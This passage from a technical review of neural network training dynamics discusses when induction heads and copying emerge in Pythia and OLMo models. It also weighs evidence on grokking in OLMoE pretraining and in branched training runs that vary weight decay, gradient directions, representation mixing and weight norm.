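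The order therefore isn't limited to one family or to invented languages. But all of these models learned to copy, so the checks provide no evidence about false alarms. The lead in the second OLMo model is also uncertain, because copying could have appeared at any point in a gap of 20 billion tokens.

The five Pythia models also can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs, because they all acquired the ability between the same two checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues give a reason. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, they found that the number of updates before induction heads begin to form depends on the batch size $B$ and the context length $C$, but not detectably on model size:

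$$U\approx\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 390 updates for every size and seed. This is somewhat early, because Howe found almost no sign of induction heads at step 512, but it is the right order of magnitude. A formula like this can forecast the timing for a new configuration before training starts, but it can't explain the differences in timing between seeds that Howe's precursor predicts.

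### Grokking in a single pretraining run

The lack of a comparison group also limits the main report of grokking in a large model. In *Grokking in Pretraining?* (the published version of *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*), Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) analysed ten checkpoints from one training run of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them.

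Li and colleagues counted a training passage as memorised once its loss became low and stayed low. They grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, and paired each group with training passages on similar subjects. In four mathematics pairs, the model answered the questions correctly 120,000 to 485,000 steps after it memorised the passages.

"Memorised" has an unusual meaning here. OLMoE is trained on most of its text about once, so it could not yet have been trained on most of the passages that count as memorised at step 5,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation. The delay may therefore be between an easier form of generalisation (predicting similar text) and a harder one (answering questions), unlike the delay in modular arithmetic.

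To monitor progress without test data, they recorded each training passage's pathway, which is the list of experts the model used for it at each layer. Pathway distance is the number of changes needed to turn one pathway into another. The pathways of a group of passages continued to become more alike after the loss on those passages had levelled off. The choice of experts also changed more smoothly from layer to layer, as measured by pathway consistency. Across four subject areas, both measures had correlations with test accuracy of at least 0.92 in absolute value, while training and validation loss had weaker or inconsistent ones.

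But no run in the study failed to generalise. Li and colleagues focused on test questions that the model eventually answered consistently, and calculated the correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. This left very few points. The rank correlations for mathematics in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (absolute values 0.949, 0.316, 0.211 and 0.105) exactly match values that four checkpoints with one tie can produce. With so few points, any two quantities that change steadily will be strongly correlated. The number of training steps would probably have tracked accuracy about as well as the pathways did.

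The study also measured pathway distance between mathematics and code passages. This distance fluctuated without consistently falling, so the model was not simply using the same experts for everything. A separate model with 55 million parameters showed the same trends as OLMoE, but this was also a single run that improved.

OLMoE itself may contain a closer equivalent of failed runs. Li and colleagues could examine memorised passages whose matching questions the model still answered wrongly at the end of training. If the pathways of these passages had converged just as much, convergence would indicate longer training rather than generalisation.

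### What several seeds could add

Some public collections have more than one run per configuration, although Howe writes that they have only one. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 further Pythia runs in *PolyPythias*, making ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each run has 154 checkpoints, but these are too far apart to repeat Howe's test of induction timing. If Pythia's seeds vary by about 30%, as Howe's did, all of them could acquire induction between steps 512 and 1,000, where there are no checkpoints.

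Researchers can sometimes retrain a run and save checkpoints more often. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) identifies seeds that exactly reproduce the starting weights of models in DataDecide, another public collection. However, a rebuilt model with 150 million parameters had an average benchmark score 1.3 standard deviations from the original's, so rebuilding a failed run may not reproduce the failure.

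PolyPythias is more useful for differences that develop later. Two of the ten largest models had sudden rises in training loss and ended with unusually low scores. van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of each checkpoint's weights to sort the checkpoints into five states. The two poor runs left the usual sequence of states long before their scores fell. This early difference was clear in hindsight but did not provide an early forecast, because van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final performance.

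The collection also contains runs that failed to learn copying without being designed to fail. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested the same ten seeds per size on a prompt that requires continuing a repeated sequence. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters solved it by the end of training, but some seeds at smaller sizes never did. The successful runs gained the ability at widely varying times, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are often enough to distinguish when different seeds learned it. In one model they examined closely, a previous-token pattern and a copying pattern both appeared around the time it solved the task.

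These failed seeds would be a good test of Howe's alarm because they had the same kind of data and the same architecture as the successes. If their previous-token heads formed and copying did not follow, the precursor would have raised false alarms in runs that nobody had blocked. The success labels would need checking first, because Baherwani and colleagues tested each model on a single prompt at the final checkpoint, and a model can fail one prompt but copy well in general. A failed model may also have learned to copy and then lost the ability, as a 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly did in Howe's study.

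Researchers would also have to allow for ordinary differences between seeds, because a difference between a failed seed and a successful one is informative only if it is larger than the usual difference between two successful seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models with different seeds first converge and then diverge sharply, and that small models never converge again. All the failures are at the three smallest sizes, so there can be at most 30.

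## Branching a run to test whether its outcome is settled

An early signal that differs between seeds that succeed and seeds that fail can have three explanations. The signal may help cause generalisation. Some setting, such as weight decay, may both produce the signal and determine the outcome. Or the network may already be building the general solution, with the signal reflecting that progress before accuracy does.

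Weight decay was a shared setting in Sager and colleagues' experiments. They trained networks with several strengths of it, and every network with weight decay grokked while those without it did not. At epoch 300, when test accuracy was still zero, the networks that would grok already had less weight in directions that don't affect the training answers. But weight decay shrinks those weights whether or not they matter for generalisation. No single cut-off for the amount of weight in these directions predicted the outcome across learning rules.

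*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) gives the best-known example of hidden progress. In one run, restricted loss (the loss of the general solution alone) began to fall between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while ordinary test loss stayed flat.

The explanations predict different results when researchers intervene:

| The early signal is... | If we change only the signal | If we copy the run once the signal appears, then remove weight decay |
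|---|---|---|
| a cause of generalisation | grokking comes sooner, later or not at all | the copy still groks, provided the signal stays as it was |
| a by-product of weight decay | nothing changes | the copy may fail despite the signal |
| progress already made | nothing changes, unless we undo the progress | the later we make the copy, the more likely it is to grok |

A partly formed general solution is both a sign of progress and a cause of the later rise in accuracy.

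### Copying a run midway

Branching means saving a run's full training state and continuing from it more than once. The state includes the weights, the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. One branch continues unchanged and another continues with a change $u$. If $T(S,u)$ is the grokking time after continuing from state $S$, the effect of the change is

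$$\Delta T=T(S,u)-T(S,0)$$

Both branches have the same seed, width, training set and history, so none of these can explain a difference between them. Wang's comparison of grokked and ungrokked groups could not rule out width or history.

The unchanged branch has to reproduce the original run, which can be difficult. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* describes two sets of branches from the same reported state at step 44,000, each with an unchanged control. The two controls already differed ten steps later, and test accuracy eventually fell to 17% in one and 44% in the other.

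Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, guarded against this by running some unchanged branches twice and requiring every number in the model and optimiser to match. Truong also tested whether an effect depends on which batches come next, by running three pairs of branches from each of 114 saved states. Each pair used different batches. The two branches within a pair used the same batches and differed only in that one had its weight decay tripled for 200 steps.

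The effect of a pulse on test loss at 500 steps had a reliability of 0.934, where 1 would mean that repeats from the same state always agreed. Reliability was lower over longer periods. A network's response to a pulse therefore depends largely on its current state, at least in the short term and in these runs, all of which grokked.

Truong then looked for that property in 15 measurements of the weights, internal activity and gradients. The measurements helped predict how the response would vary within a run. They also seemed to improve the matching of states across runs that would respond alike, by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. A signal can therefore track progress within each run even if the same value means something different in another run. A fixed alarm threshold requires that value to mean the same thing in every run.

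Branching can't show how often a signal precedes success in new seeds; that requires a population of runs. A branch also tests an outcome only under the conditions chosen for it, and success that survives one change may not survive another. Networks failed to grok when Truong and colleagues removed weight decay at memorisation, but *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing it after grokking lowered accuracy by only 0.009 on a task with nested brackets. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) found that networks that had generalised could lose the ability when training continued on a small enough part of the data.

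Branches can also narrow down when an outcome becomes settled. In the five collapses studied in *Post-Grokking Collapse*, rounding errors in the loss calculation had distorted the gradients. Correcting these errors from step 15,000 prevented all five collapses until at least step 20,000, but correcting them only at the update that caused the collapse prevented none. The collapses were therefore still avoidable at step 15,000, but this correction could no longer prevent them when applied only at that final update.

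### Short pulses of weight decay

Lin and Wang used branching to study the plateau between memorisation and generalisation. Once a run reached 100% training accuracy, they saved its state every 25 epochs and made ten branches from each state. They raised weight decay by 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 or 0.25 in five branches and lowered it by the same amounts in the other five. After 500 epochs, they restored the original value and continued training, up to epoch 40,000 if necessary. They made no branches in the last 1,000 epochs before the original run reached 95% test accuracy.

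They did this for 70 runs on three tasks, with 23,926 starting points and 239,260 branches in total. The last column of the table is calculated from their settings.

| Task | Runs | Branches | Usual weight decay | Size of pulse relative to usual decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two numbers are both even or both odd | 30 | 81,190 | 5.0 | 1–5% |
| Parity of three bits in a string of 50 | 24 | 89,750 | 1.5 | 3–17% |
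| Addition modulo 67 | 16 | 68,320 | 2.0 | 2.5–12.5% |

Lin and Wang's main example is a run on the first task that fitted its training data at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Pulses before about epoch 5,000 changed the grokking time, but in no consistent order. A larger increase in weight decay might have less effect than a smaller one, or the opposite effect. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, the effects began to follow the size and direction of the pulse. The more a pulse raised weight decay, the earlier the network grokked, and the more it lowered weight decay, the later. This order appeared about 4,000 epochs before the original run reached 90% test accuracy, while its test accuracy was still at chance.

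To measure the order across runs, they fitted a straight line to the effects of the five increases, and another to those of the five decreases. Five randomly ordered effects give an average $R^2$ of 1/4, so they rescaled it:

$$R^2_{\text{corr}}=\frac{R^2-1/4}{1-1/4}$$

This score is 0 on average for random order and 1 for a perfect line. Averaged over the 30 runs on the first task, it rose towards 1 by the end of the plateau. The other tasks showed the same change from disorder to order, though at different times.

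A gradual change in the size of the weights doesn't explain this. On the first task, average weight size stayed within about 4% of its starting value during the plateau, and changes in it were almost uncorrelated with changes in the score (median correlation −0.03).

Lin and Wang also tested whether a pulse led the network to a different solution or only changed when it arrived. They took the original run's weights $\theta_A$ and the branch's weights $\theta_B$, each from the moment it first reached 95% test accuracy, and measured test loss $L$ at 51 points on the straight line between them. The loss barrier is the greatest rise above what the two ends would suggest:

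$$\max_{0\le s\le 1}\Big[L\big((1-s)\theta_A+s\theta_B\big)-(1-s)L(\theta_A)-sL(\theta_B)\Big]$$

A barrier near zero means no point on the line between the two solutions is much worse than the solutions themselves. The barriers were often high after early pulses and fell towards zero when the pulses came later, even though the later pulses still changed the grokking time.

Later branches also have less time to drift apart, which could lower the barriers. To check this, Lin and Wang compared pulses only 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed the branches for several thousand epochs. Branches from the earlier pulses moved away from the original run's direction, while those from the later pulses mostly kept to it. This makes lack of time a less likely explanation, although the comparison covers only a two-dimensional projection of the weights.

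These results support the view that a network can be committed to a solution well before test accuracy rises, while the time it takes to reach that solution can still be changed. They don't establish a single moment of commitment. On the first task, the barriers fell at about the time the effects became ordered by dose, but in modular addition the barriers were low well before then. When Lin and Wang repeated the experiment with a different penalty on the weights, the test-loss barrier was near zero for most of the plateau, but the effects became clearly ordered by dose only close to the time of generalisation.

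The test also shows only that pulses of this size don't change the solution. Changing weight decay by 5% for 500 epochs is a small disturbance, and removing weight decay altogether late in the plateau might still prevent grokking. The early scatter in grokking times is harder to interpret, because any tiny disturbance might cause it. Branches with small random changes to the weights would help show how much of the scatter is due to weight decay.

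All 70 original runs grokked, so the experiments can't show whether the effects also become ordered in runs that fail. A failed run has no grokking time to shift, but Truong's method of measuring the effect on test loss after 500 steps would work both for runs that grok and for runs that fail. The ordering also can't be used as an alarm in its present form, because Lin and Wang can measure it only after the branches have grokked.

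However, in some of these successful runs on the first task, many branches failed to reach 95% test accuracy by epoch 40,000. Lin and Wang plot these branches in grey and leave them out of the barrier calculations. They also leave a starting point out of the linearity score for increases or decreases if any of its five branches in that direction failed to reach 90%. The failed branches would be unusually well-matched controls, since each shares its whole history up to the pulse with a run that succeeded. If failures became rarer with later pulses, that would be direct evidence that success itself, and not only the choice of solution, was becoming settled.

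### Suppressing and boosting curvature

Lin and Wang changed weight decay without trying to control a particular internal signal. Xu tried to intervene on the process behind one, the commutator defect (the effect of swapping two updates). In the modular arithmetic study, Xu first trained networks normally and found the main directions in which their attention weights moved. Xu then retrained them and, from step 500, weakened the part of the gradient outside 16 such directions:

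$$g\;\rightarrow\;g_{\parallel}+(1-s)\,g_{\perp}$$

Here $g_{\parallel}$ is the part of the gradient within those directions and $g_{\perp}$ is the rest. At $s=0.75$, grokking came 600–800 steps later on all four operations. At $s=1$, which removes $g_{\perp}$ entirely, none of the 12 runs grokked. Xu concludes that movement outside the main directions is necessary for grokking.

This intervention changed far more than the defect. It restricted the gradient to 16 of about 290,000 directions, and Xu found that restricting it at full strength to 16 random directions also prevented grokking. If weight decay stayed on, it would also have kept shrinking weights that the gradient could no longer properly maintain. At Xu's usual settings, a weight under decay alone falls to about 5% of its size in 3,000 steps, so the networks may have lost what they had already learned.

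The partial suppression seems more informative because random directions had little effect at those strengths, though they are a weak control here. Sixteen random directions contain less than 1% of a typical gradient's length, so at $s=0.75$ almost the whole gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size. Xu's optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels this uniform change because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. A fairer control would use other directions that contain as much of the gradient as the main ones do.

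Xu also tried to raise the defect by pushing the weights in the direction of the difference between the two update orders. The pushes were 50–500 times as large as a gradient step, yet all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, around step 3,200, as they did with random pushes. This is evidence against the defect causing grokking only if the pushes raised the defect, which they may not have done, because moving the weights in that direction doesn't necessarily increase the curvature at the new position.

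Xu reports that raising the defect does speed up grokking on two other tasks: Dyck, in which a network tracks how deeply brackets are nested, and SCAN, the command-to-action task. Xu retrained these networks from the same initial weights instead of branching midway. On Dyck, a single push along the commutator direction brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient brought it forward by about 40%.

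That noise is close to ordinary random noise, because a random direction in 150,000 dimensions is almost always nearly at right angles to the gradient. The noise helped nearly as much as the targeted push, so the benefit on Dyck may have come from disturbing the network, with no special role for the defect.

The evidence from SCAN is weaker. The run with noise grokked at about step 8,500, 11% sooner than the normal run that Xu calls the fastest, which took about 9,500 steps. Xu gives the difference as 32%. In Xu's sweep at the same learning rate, three normal runs grokked even sooner, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. A single large push stopped the model from grokking on SCAN within the budget.

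Suppression slowed or prevented grokking on both tasks, but as in modular arithmetic, it did not isolate the signal. Sivasankar's withdrawn causal claim rested on an intervention with the same problem.

### Mixing representations and controlling weight size

Truong and colleagues mixed the representations of different examples to keep spectral entropy from falling. If $z_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $z_j$ that of another example in the batch, the network had to answer from

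$$\tilde z_i=0.9\,z_i+0.1\,z_j$$

This change delayed grokking by 5,020 steps. Weight size might have changed too, so Truong and colleagues ran a norm-matched version with 30 networks, in which they also rescaled the weights to match the normal runs. The 28 networks that grokked did so at step 22,664 on average, compared with 14,360 in ten normal runs. Truong and colleagues conclude from this delay of 8,304 steps ($p=5\times10^{-5}$) that entropy, not weight size, was the main cause.

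The average leaves out the two networks that had not grokked by step 50,000. Counting them as if they had grokked at that step would raise the average delay to about 10,100 steps, so the published figure is too low. The evidence for a delay is convincing, but its cause is less clear.

Mixing doesn't directly raise the entropy. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the original representations and the examples are paired at random, the covariance of the mixed ones is approximately

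$$(0.9^2+0.1^2)\,\Sigma=0.82\,\Sigma$$

Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so each keeps its share of the total and the entropy stays the same. Any effect on entropy must come from how the network trains when other examples contaminate its representations. This contamination could delay grokking in several ways besides changing entropy, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out changes to the gradients or to the optimiser's running averages.

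The rescaling may have had its own effect, since the delay was longer with it than without it. A group with rescaling but no mixing would have tested this. The comparison also can't show that weight size is unimportant, because the groups were matched on it.

A later study found that it has a large effect. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained networks without attention on addition modulo 59. Networks with the same seed had identical histories up to the intervention. From then on, the researchers rescaled the weights after every step to hold their total size at a fixed multiple $\rho$ of the size at which the network normally grokked. Between $\rho=0.85$ and $1.15$, the grokking time followed

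$$T_{\text{grok}}\propto e^{7.4\rho}$$

Each 15% increase in $\rho$ roughly tripled the time. The median time rose from 1,492 steps at $\rho=0.85$ to 27,925 at $\rho=1.30$, by which point the growth was slowing.

This intervention isolates its target better than the others, though not perfectly. Larger weights make each update smaller relative to the weights, which could slow training by itself. But raising the learning rate eightfold at $\rho=1.30$ shortened the median only to 16,893 steps, so relative step size is unlikely to explain most of the 19-fold difference. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely had little effect, because training soon brought them back to their usual size.

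The result depends on architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, the grokking time was even more sensitive to weight size. With layer normalisation, which makes the scale of many weights irrelevant to the output, holding any one group of weights at a larger size at most doubled the grokking time.

The study also shows that an intervention that only delays grokking can seem to prevent it. At the lowest learning rate, no network held at $\rho=1.30$ grokked within 20,000 steps, which Truong and colleagues had earlier interpreted as prevention. By step 30,000, between 12 and 16 of the 16 seeds had grokked at each learning rate, and in a repeat experiment that allowed up to 160,000 steps, all of the networks grokked.
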